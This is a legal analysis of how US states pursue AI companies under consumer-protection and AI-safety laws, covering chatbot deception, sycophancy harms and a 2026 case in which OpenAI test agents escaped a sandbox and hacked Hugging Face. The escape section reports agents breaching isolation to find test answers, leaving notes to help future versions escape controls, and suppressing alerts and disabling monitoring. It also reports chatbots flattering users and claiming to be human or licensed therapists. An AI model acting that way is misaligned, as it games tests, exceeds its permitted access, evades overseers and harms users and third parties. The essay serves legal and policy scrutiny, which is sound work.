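The claim's meaning also depends on what the company is counting. If a summary contains 20 separate statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 5,000 summaries. A hospital that read the figure as one per 100,000 summaries would think the software 20 times safer than it was, which is why the duty to explain a metric is useful.

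A state would rather challenge the evidence for a claimed error rate than try to disprove the rate. If Texas had checked 100,000 summaries, it would have needed to find at least four severe errors to reject Pieces's claim with 95% confidence, since three could fairly easily be bad luck. A state might win with fewer, because a civil court requires only that something be more likely than not. But it is much easier to ask Pieces how many summaries it had checked.

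### A safety policy that the company does not follow

Many AI companies publish policies on how they test models and what they will do if the tests go badly. Suppose one says on its website that it tests every new model for harmful replies to teenagers before release, and then releases a model without testing it for them. Internal documents would make the falsehood easy to prove, particularly if staff had objected. The company would have a better defence if it had written that it "aims" to test, or if it had changed its practice and promptly updated the page.

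Materiality is the hard element here, because hardly any users read such policies, and it's difficult to argue that a document affected the choices of people who never saw it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but it lets a company rebut this, and records showing that few people visited the page would be quite good evidence. A state could answer that journalists, schools and parents' groups do read the policies and pass on what they learn.

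Bracewell and Syed (2026) write in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that Texas claims the power to pursue a deceptive practice whether or not it involved, reached or harmed any consumer. They cite the state's petition against the gaming company Roblox, and warn that on this reading a company could break the law with an old, obscure or subjective statement that differs from what it does. They write from the defence side, but the worry is reasonable. The FTC requires materiality partly so that the law concerns statements that matter to somebody.

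### When the model makes the claim

More unusually, Florida's complaint alleges that ChatGPT's use of "I" and of emotional language is itself a false representation that ChatGPT has human characteristics. The hardest part of the case is persuading a judge that ChatGPT's words count as OpenAI's representation, because OpenAI did not write them. A state has to establish this before it can show that a chatbot's words were deceptive.

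The state has decent arguments. A company can be liable for what its sales representatives say, even though it does not script every conversation. An AI company also trains the model, decides how human it should sound, and profits from its conversations. And because deception does not require intent, the state does not have to show that anybody at the company wanted the chatbot to claim to be human.

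The company can reply that a salesperson is an agent with instructions, while a model may produce a sentence that nobody foresaw, sometimes because the user pushed it to. On Character.AI, another user may have invented the character. The Consumer Federation of America's *Mental Health Chatbot Complaint* (2025) argues, however, that people who create characters do not control how the model works and have very little ability to determine its output. If so, only the company can do much about what the characters say.

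One early ruling favours the states. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a private claim under the state's UDAP statute to proceed against Character Technologies, on allegations that its characters insisted they were real people and that some presented themselves as mental health professionals. The judge assumed the allegations were true, as judges do at that stage. She also noted that the complaint never specifically alleged that the boy in the case had believed the therapist characters were licensed. That omission would matter less if an attorney general sued for an injunction.

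Whether these statements are deceptive depends heavily on context. Someone who asks a chatbot to play a ship's captain is not misled when it says it has been at sea for 30 years, but someone who sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person, and is told yes, probably is. A notice at the bottom of the screen would not necessarily protect the company, because the FTC does not accept that a routine disclaimer always cures a misleading message. The teenage audience matters most here, since a 13-year-old may reasonably believe the character over the notice.

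A chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist is making a false statement, but deception is harder to prove when a chatbot only offers something like therapy. In an earlier case that the 5-Hour Energy judges discussed, Washington sued alternative practitioners who had no medical licences. The state lost because the practitioners had not claimed to be licensed doctors and were skilled at the tests they advertised. By that reasoning, a state would have to show that the chatbot was bad at what it offered to do.

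Deception law fits less well when a chatbot is wrong about something other than itself. "I am human" is a claim about the product that affects how people use it, while "You can safely take these two drugs together" is a faulty answer from the product. A state could argue that OpenAI's advertising led users to trust such answers, but then the deceptive statement is the advertising. Treating every wrong answer as a deceptive representation would make a company liable for ordinary errors that it had openly warned users to expect.

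### Does the law reward silence?

Suppose two companies release equally dangerous chatbots. One publishes its test results, a detailed safety policy and a page for parents, while the other publishes only a one-sentence warning that its chatbot may produce harmful content. An attorney general looking for false statements has dozens to check at the first company and almost none at the second, so a cautious lawyer would advise the first company to publish less.

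The FTC's own letter supports the objection, stating that "not all omissions are deceptive", even when the information would have helped consumers. The Texas approach makes the problem worse, because an old statement that nobody remembers can still create liability.

The states can reasonably reply that saying nothing can mislead too. The FTC treats offering a product for sale as an implied statement that it is fit for its purpose, so a company that knows otherwise must say so. If the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary buyer would need the missing information, the FTC presumes that the information was material. California won the mesh case largely because the company's instructions had left out risks. A company that shows teenagers using its chatbot for homework and companionship has implied that the chatbot is suitable for them, even if the company never calls it "safe".

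This reply covers less than it seems to, partly because a general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose to be fit for. The FTC also sometimes requires evidence of what consumers assumed. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers thought Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The constitution can also limit claims based on overall impressions. In *State of Washington v. TVI, Inc* (2023), the Washington Supreme Court ordered that a deception suit against a chain of thrift shops be dismissed on free-speech grounds.

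Full disclosure is an even better defence against a deception claim than silence. A company that prominently tells parents its chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm has not deceived them, even though the chatbot is no less dangerous. An attorney general would then have to argue that selling it is unfair.

In practice, few companies could sell their products while being that frank or saying that little, because hospitals want an error rate before they buy medical software and parents want reassurance. Companies have the strongest incentive to withhold information that ordinary customers never ask for, such as detailed test results and internal safety procedures. Outside researchers rely on this information to judge how dangerous a model is. Some legislatures have responded by requiring developers to publish it, and a settlement can impose a similar duty on a single company. Pieces, for example,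 could stop advertising its hallucination rate, but while its settlement lasts it would still have to tell hospitals what its software gets wrong.

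## When a model's behaviour is an unfair practice

An unfairness claim concerns what a product does to people, so a state can bring one even against a company that has been frank about its chatbot's dangers. Unfairness claims suit complaints about a model's behaviour better than deception claims do. Two of the four counts that Florida brings under its UDAP statute allege unfair practices.

### The federal test and its rivals

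The modern federal test comes from a letter that the FTC (1980) sent to two senators. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress later wrote this test into section 45(n) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2018). The section covers a practice that "causes or is likely to cause" such injury, so the FTC can act before any injury occurs.

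The test replaced a looser one, which lawyers call the cigarette rule because the FTC set it out in 1964 in a rule on cigarette advertising. Under the older test, the agency considered whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it caused substantial injury. By 1980 the FTC thought the part about immorality added little, since truly unethical conduct almost always also injures consumers or violates public policy. The agency had never relied on immorality alone and promised not to do so in the future.

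Some state courts kept the older test. Sawchak and Nelson (2012) argued that North Carolina's courts should at least also require that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. Florida's Supreme Court used the older test in 2003, but a Florida appeals court used the modern one in 2014, and the Florida Attorney General pleads both against OpenAI. The choice of test could decide a case. Under the older test, a judge who thought a chatbot's flattery of lonely teenagers was unscrupulous and against public policy would not have to decide whether the teenagers could have stopped using the chatbot or what they gained from it. Companies can fairly object that they cannot know in advance what a judge will find immoral.

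Florida also alleges that OpenAI's practices are unconscionable. Unconscionability comes from contract law and requires both that one side had no meaningful choice and that the terms unreasonably favour the other. Florida bases the lack of choice on OpenAI's take-it-or-leave-it terms of use, which no teenager could realistically negotiate. The second requirement fits the case badly, because Florida objects to misleading assurances and missing safety features rather than to anything in the contract.

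Some state statutes do not ban unfair practices. Texas's general ban covers "false, misleading, or deceptive" acts, and Kansas's statute covers deceptive and unconscionable ones. Both states have sued OpenAI, but neither can simply copy Florida's unfairness counts.

### The everyday effects of flattery

Sycophancy is hard to assess under the federal test because it can affect every conversation, usually mildly. The FTC counts financial loss and "unwarranted health and safety risks" as substantial injury, but does not ordinarily count emotional harm. It also accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial, as can a significant risk of concrete harm. A state could therefore argue that sycophancy slightly harms millions of users, or puts a few in serious danger.

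The evidence of mild damage is better because researchers can study such damage in experiments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 leading models Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The researchers then had 800 people in the United States discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. After eight turns, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves as more in the right than people with the disapproving one did, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

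That is a sizeable effect for one conversation. But the experiment had no neutral chatbot, so the disapproving one may have caused part of the gap by making people more contrite. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person, and no worse at seeing that person's side, than users of the neutral one.

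In their main experiment, they assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of seven, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, but they did not spend less time with others. A judge would struggle to call a fifth of a point a substantial injury. The state could reply that the total harm is substantial because hundreds of millions of people use these products, but that argument is less convincing for small drops in satisfaction than for small losses of money.

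The evidence on dependence is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed chatbot users twice. Among 331 people who kept using chatbots, those who used them more intensively at the second survey had somewhat lower well-being at that point. But intensity of use at the first survey did not predict well-being at the second, so unhappy people may turn to chatbots more.

### What the weekly figures can't show

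As evidence of serious harm, the states have OpenAI's own figures. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though these groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) calculate that roughly 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania, but they note that nobody outside OpenAI has validated the estimates.

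None of this shows that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Among 800 million people, many would be suicidal or psychotic in any given week even if chatbots did not exist, and people in distress may be especially likely to talk to one. The figures could be the same even if ChatGPT were helping most of these people. OpenAI estimated how many people were at risk, but the number harmed also depends on the share whose condition ChatGPT worsened. That share could be zero. If it was 1% of the 560,000, ChatGPT harmed 5,600 people that week.

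Researchers' knowledge of the share of users made worse comes mostly from individual cases. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 people whose long conversations with chatbots left them confident in outlandish beliefs. Such cases often have other possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had brought on his psychosis. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed him as psychotic. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients in earlier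 decades believed the radio or television was sending them messages. Few people would say that television caused their illness.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to separate cause from coincidence. It analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, many of whom had experienced delusions while using chatbots. An automated system labelled each message as delusional or not. The chatbot's delusional messages helped predict the user's later ones, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predicted. A statistical model in which the chatbot and the user influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user.

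This is still not proof, because a third factor, such as a week without sleep, could make both the person and the chatbot's replies more delusional. The sample also came largely from a group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so it cannot show how often this happens. A proper experiment would have to expose people to a chatbot that might feed their delusions, which Mehta and colleagues say would be unethical.

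A state may have to show only that injury is likely, on the ordinary civil standard of more probable than not. Making an existing illness worse counts as an injury. One of the FTC's examples of an unfair safety risk is a company that gave away sample razor blades in a way that let them reach small children, and the agency did not mention any child who had been cut.

OpenAI's records could provide better evidence than any of these studies. The company tests new versions of its models on small groups of users before releasing them to everyone. An attorney general could demand the data from these tests and check whether signs of distress rose more among users who got a more sycophantic version than among similar users who did not.

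### Who could have avoided it

The FTC normally expects consumers to protect themselves by choosing between products. It steps in when a seller creates or takes advantage of an obstacle to free choice. How much this standard helps a state depends on who the user is.

An adult who has read a clear warning that ChatGPT tends to agree with people can ask it for criticism, ask a friend instead, or stop using it. If she invests her savings in a bad business plan because ChatGPT praised it, a judge would probably find that she could have avoided the loss.

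Her lawyer could reply that such warnings do not work. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the "AI" reply less, but it influenced them just as much. Participants also often described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "honest". However, nobody had warned them about flattery, and a specific warning might do better. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* contains a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief. This shows that good sense is not a complete defence, but the model does not measure how often real people spiral in this way.

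A 14-year-old has a much stronger claim. The American Psychological Association has warned that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a bot's accuracy and intent, as Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) notes. OpenAI would say that parents can protect their children, since it asks for their permission and offers them controls. That is a reasonable answer for how long a child spends on ChatGPT, but a poor one for what happens in a private conversation. Kentucky describes a girl who told Character.AI's chatbots more than 50 times that she intended to kill herself, without the company notifying her parents. Her parents could hardly have avoided a danger that only the company could see.

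A person in a delusional state may be unable to avoid the harm because the illness removes the judgement needed to do so. The FTC treats undue influence over "highly susceptible" buyers as unfair, such as selling fraudulent cures to people with cancer. OpenAI could answer that the seller of a fraudulent cure targets cancer patients, while ChatGPT treats all users alike, and that many of these users were well when they signed up and could have stopped then. But Au Yeung and colleagues found that most reported cases begin with ordinary use and drift gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to stop. One accountant, for example, first used a chatbot for office tasks.

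OpenAI's weekly estimates also weaken its defence, because they show that it can identify at least some of these users from what they write. A state would do well to define the unfair practice narrowly, as continuing to affirm the beliefs of users who show signs of psychosis, because then it would not matter that most adults can look after themselves.

### Better than what?

A narrow definition also helps the state when a judge weighs benefits against harms, because the result depends on what the judge compares ChatGPT with. If the judge compares it with having no chatbot, OpenAI almost certainly wins. People use ChatGPT for work, advice and company, and even *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper about users who drift into crisis, accepts that many of the benefits are real.

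Under the federal test, only the benefits that the practice itself produces count. If the practice is sycophancy, the right comparison is with a less flattering version of the same chatbot. Both versions give the same help with homework or code, so OpenAI has to justify the flattery by its own benefits.

A company could argue that people like sycophantic chatbots. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. The FTC generally respects consumers' choices, so a judge should give this some weight. But the three-week experiment found no sign that feeling understood by a chatbot made people feel better understood by other humans or humbler about their own views.

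OpenAI could also argue that its competitors' models are sycophantic too. All 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested were sycophantic, and a user annoyed by blunt answers from OpenAI's model might switch to a worse product. This is a reason for an industry-wide rule, but it is a weak defence, because a practice can be unfair even if every company follows it. If a competitor's model flattered less and was just as useful, the state could cite it to show that OpenAI could have done the same.

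The FTC also considers the burdens a remedy would impose, and for chatbots the largest may fall on users the chatbot wrongly turns away. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 700 of them show signs of psychosis or mania, the rate OpenAI estimated. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 200 of everyone else. It would correctly flag 630 people and wrongly flag about 5,000, who might include novelists, nurses and people grieving for a parent.

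If the chatbot responds to a flag with a more careful answer and the number of a crisis line, a wrong flag does little harm. If it ends the conversation, about eight people lose its help for each one it correctly identifies, and some of those it identifies may have nobody else to talk to. The company also can't simply program the chatbot to contradict people, because contradicting a delusion often does not work. A state therefore has a stronger case for asking for better replies than for refusals.

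### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally showed that it could offer a less sycophantic chatbot. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that the company released on April 24 and 25. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

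OpenAI blames a combination of changes that had each looked good separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had some warning, because a few expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off". Its published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but its release process included no specific test for it. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

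The state would have very strong evidence that a safer design was feasible during those few days, because OpenAI had offered one to the same users the week before and could restore it in a day. The episode also makes popularity a less convincing benefit, since users' approval had misled the company.

OpenAI's rollback of the April update proves less about the version of GPT-4o it restored, and most of the alleged harm involves that ordinary version or earlier ones. The Florida Attorney General links GPT-4o to Adam Raine, Sam Nelson and three other users, and quotes OpenAI's admission that the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But that admission, in OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is about the April update. Raine died earlier that month, before the update came out. In his case, the Attorney General needs evidence that OpenAI could have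 made the ordinary GPT-4o safer.

For its October 2025 changes, OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, wrote guides to good and bad replies, and retrained its default model, by then GPT-5. It estimates that 65% to 80% fewer replies in sensitive conversations fell short of its standards afterwards. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so these percentages are less exact than they look.

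OpenAI can argue that what it managed in October 2025 was not possible when it released GPT-4o in 2024. Courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of earlier fault, but if a company denies that a precaution was feasible, they may admit the improvements to show that it was. I expect this denial to be difficult for OpenAI, because asking clinicians what a good reply looks like required no new technology. Florida also alleges that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing from months to one week to launch a day before Google. If that is true, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it did what it could.

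### What unfairness law reaches

The law works best where the danger is physical, the user is a child or visibly ill, and the company could have known this from the conversation. A chatbot that keeps helping a 14-year-old plan suicide meets every part of the federal test. The potential injury is death, a child in that state cannot be expected to avoid it, and nobody benefits from the help. Sexual role-play with children and advice to teenagers on taking dangerous drugs are nearly as clear. Affirming the delusions of someone who shows signs of psychosis is too, except that the state would face a serious dispute over causation.

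A state would find it much harder to show that flattering healthy adults is unfair. The measured effects are small and mostly subjective, many people prefer flattery, and they can stop using the chatbot. A state would have similar trouble with a chatbot's warm, human-sounding style, which Florida also attacks. Cheng and colleagues varied the style of replies separately from their content and found that a human-like tone did not significantly alter how much flattery changed people's judgement. Isolated errors are also difficult to challenge, because any chatbot that answers millions of medical questions will get some wrong. A state would have to show that a feasible change would have made dangerous answers rarer without making useful ones much worse.

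Other harms fall largely outside the test because the people who suffer them are not the company's consumers. The gunman at Florida State University used ChatGPT, but the people he shot were not injured through their own use of it. Florida's claims of negligence and public nuisance suit their injuries better.

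## Laboratory conduct and dangers with no injured consumer

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. To measure their full ability, it had reduced the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. AI agents running on the models got out of a test environment that should have been isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

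About 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to the California lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models and data.

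The direct victim was another company, and one of the models had never been on sale. Attorneys general still responded, at first using consumer protection laws.

### The letter from fifteen states

On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General (2026), Brenna Bird, and 14 other Republicans wrote to Sam Altman. Eight of the 15 states have now sued OpenAI, Florida before the letter and Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and Texas after it. The other signatories came from Alabama, Indiana, Missouri, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Utah. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists Alaska instead of Arkansas, but Tim Griffin of Arkansas signed the letter.

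The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material. These included records of the intrusion and how OpenAI discovered it, earlier intrusions by its models, its safety procedures for tests, and any staff concerns about testing. The request also covered any notes that an agent had apparently left to help future versions of itself escape OpenAI's controls.

The letter contains no questions and did not require OpenAI to hand anything over, although Bird's office called it a demand for transparency. Its main legal effect is to preserve evidence, since a court may sanction a company that destroys records after such a warning. The attorneys general also told OpenAI not to retaliate against whistleblowers, and to "immediately cease and desist" from this kind of test until it could show it could run one safely. They mentioned consumer-protection and data-privacy laws but did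 not name a statute that would let them order this.

OpenAI replied that it took their questions seriously. It promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee, and a technical report for the attorneys general and the public, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. In a report published on August 26, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

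OpenAI also did some of what the states wanted on testing. Knowles (2026) reports in *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records* that it deactivated the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI said later in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The letter may have had little to do with this, because OpenAI already had strong reasons to avoid a second incident. A permanent halt to such tests would have been a mistake, since they are how a company finds out that a model can hack.

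### Alabama's subpoena

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, then used his power to legally compel OpenAI to respond. His *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), dated August 20, made 16 requests under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and gave OpenAI until September 14 to answer. Marshall wanted the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing, along with the related documents. By contrast, a member of Congress who had asked OpenAI for logs of the incidents complained in a second letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, that the company had not released them.

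The Alabama Attorney General (2026) said the investigation would establish whether OpenAI had violated consumer-protection law. Yet none of the subpoena's 16 requests specifically concerns OpenAI's advertising, its customers or any effect in Alabama. The closest is a request for documents showing the harm to "any person". This does not make the subpoena improper at the investigation stage, but Marshall would need a different kind of evidence to win a consumer case.

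*OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI told CNN it would share its technical report with the authorities. The article also notes that Meta and Anthropic had disclosed unsanctioned actions by their own systems during cybersecurity tests.

### Where consumer law runs out

Most UDAP statutes cover conduct in "trade or commerce". Florida defines that phrase as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something, and a company does none of these when it tests a model in its own laboratory. A state could answer that testing is one stage in making a product for sale. That argument is fair for GPT-5.6 Sol but weaker for the research model, which OpenAI says it was not about to release.

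Deception is the easier claim, because the state can rely on what OpenAI told people while it was selling ChatGPT. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there were more than 80. If the assurances were false, they resemble any other misleading safety policy.

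The state may still have to show that the difference mattered to customers. A student choosing a chatbot for homework probably doesn't care whether OpenAI lost control of its agents 27 times or 80. A business about to give those agents access to its computers might care a great deal, so I think the state's best witnesses would be business customers.

The incident only partly fits the definition of unfairness. Hugging Face and its users could not have avoided an attack they knew nothing about. OpenAI could point to the benefits of measuring a model's hacking ability, but the same test in a properly isolated environment would have had those benefits too. The state would have trouble proving injury to consumers, because Hugging Face was not acting as OpenAI's customer when the agents broke in, and its users had entrusted their data to Hugging Face, not to OpenAI. A judge could treat those users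 as consumers, but would still have to find that access to five datasets was a substantial injury.

A case over a danger that has not yet hurt anyone is harder still. The federal test covers practices "likely to cause" substantial injury, and federal judges have disagreed with the FTC about how likely the injury must be. LabMD, a medical laboratory, had exposed a file with data on about 9,300 patients, but the FTC could not point to a patient who had suffered identity theft. In November 2016 a federal appeals court put the FTC's order on hold and doubted that "likely" could include a harm with a low likelihood. The ruling was preliminary, but it came before July 2017, so Florida's judges would have to take it seriously.

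This is a serious limit for catastrophic risks, which are usually unlikely in any one case. Suppose a test has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The average loss per test is $5 million, more than many consumer frauds cause, but the disaster is not likely. If the company ran 7,000 such tests, the chance of at least one disaster would be just over 50%. A state should therefore challenge the whole testing programme rather than a single test. It would still have to prove the one in 10,000 figure, and nobody has a good way to estimate such odds for a new model.

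### California's suit over testing

California sued OpenAI over laboratory conduct on November 16, 47 days after serving an investigative subpoena. The state's Unfair Competition Law suits such a case better than most UDAP statutes because it bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" lets the state sue over breaches of other laws, including those unrelated to consumers. California also alleges a public nuisance, a claim that does not require a sale or a customer. It argues that OpenAI's testing endangers critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

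The California Attorney General says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He adds that in the preceding weeks OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. If he can prove all this, OpenAI will struggle to present the attack as an unforeseeable accident. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and told the Associated Press that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

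The penalties in a consumer statute are poorly scaled to this kind of danger. California can ask for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 losses of control counts as one violation, the maximum is $400,000. If each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack counts as one, it is $3.5 million. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 separate actions by the attackers, and penalties for each of those would come to $85 million, which is still small for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting the customers who saw misleading assurances could produce a far larger figure, but it would punish OpenAI's statements more than its laboratory conduct.

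California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, but an unreleased model has no sales from which to calculate them. The order to change how OpenAI tests its models is therefore probably the most valuable remedy the state could win.

### Laws written for AI developers

Several states have passed laws that avoid some of these problems. The attorney general enforces the four laws in the table, and none of them lets the public sue a developer for breaking its safety duties.

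| Law | Main duty on developers | Maximum penalty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
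| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | Not to develop or deploy AI with the aim of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime, among other bans | $200,000 per violation that the company cannot cure, or $40,000 a day if it continues | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado, AI Act (2024 text) | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending | $20,000 per violation | Legislators postponed it from February to June 30, 2026, then went back to rewriting it |

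SB 53 is the most relevant law to the Hugging Face incident because it covers models that a developer uses only internally. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. These companies' frameworks must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or similar crime, or a model that evades human control.

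The intrusion still seems to have fallen outside the duty to report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Any report would have gone to the state's emergency services office, not to the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that it was still strong but the work was not finished.

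KQED's reading is probably right, but the exclusion is narrower than it sounds. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The only exception is for deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, which is different from deceiving OpenAI. In October, the company also disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so deceptively and outside an evaluation, the exception would not apply.

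The duty to follow a published framework may be more useful to California than the duty to report. A company that promises a safeguard in its framework but does not use it breaks the law, even if no consumer read the promise and nobody was hurt. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments, now binding under SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). California's November complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, although its caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. If those policies were part of the published framework, each breach could carry a penalty of up to $1 million, 400 times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law.

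OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, as saying that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply, but that they may also be necessary. The existing revenue threshold would exempt most small companies if legislators kept it.

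New York's legislature originally wanted to go further than California and ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble SB 53, and the amendments removed the ban. The state's financial regulator gets a new office to oversee developers, and the attorney general can sue developers that make false statements or fail to report.

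The Texas law applies to anyone who develops a prohibited system, so the state can act before the system is sold. But the law requires intent, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Intent is equally hard to prove in a case about a chatbot and suicide, which may be why Texas relied on its older consumer law when it sued OpenAI in October.

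Colorado's 2024 act requires developers to tell the attorney general about risks before anyone sues, but only about risks of discrimination. The act would not cover a model that could hack a hospital unless the model also made decisions about people's jobs, loans or similar matters. All four laws also face federal attempts to displace state regulation of AI.

### The attorney general's power over a charity

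California and Delaware have another source of power over OpenAI, which began as a charity. Its founders gave it the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI (2025) restated this mission in a letter to California's attorney general defending its restructuring plans. A charity's beneficiaries usually cannot sue if its directors neglect its purpose, so the attorney general can sue on their behalf. California has this power because OpenAI operates there, and Delaware because OpenAI is incorporated there.

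The power was especially useful in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure as a more conventional company that could raise money from investors. In September the two attorneys general told OpenAI that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, according to the Associated Press's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025). In October they allowed the restructuring on conditions. Delaware put its conditions in a statement of no objection, and California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

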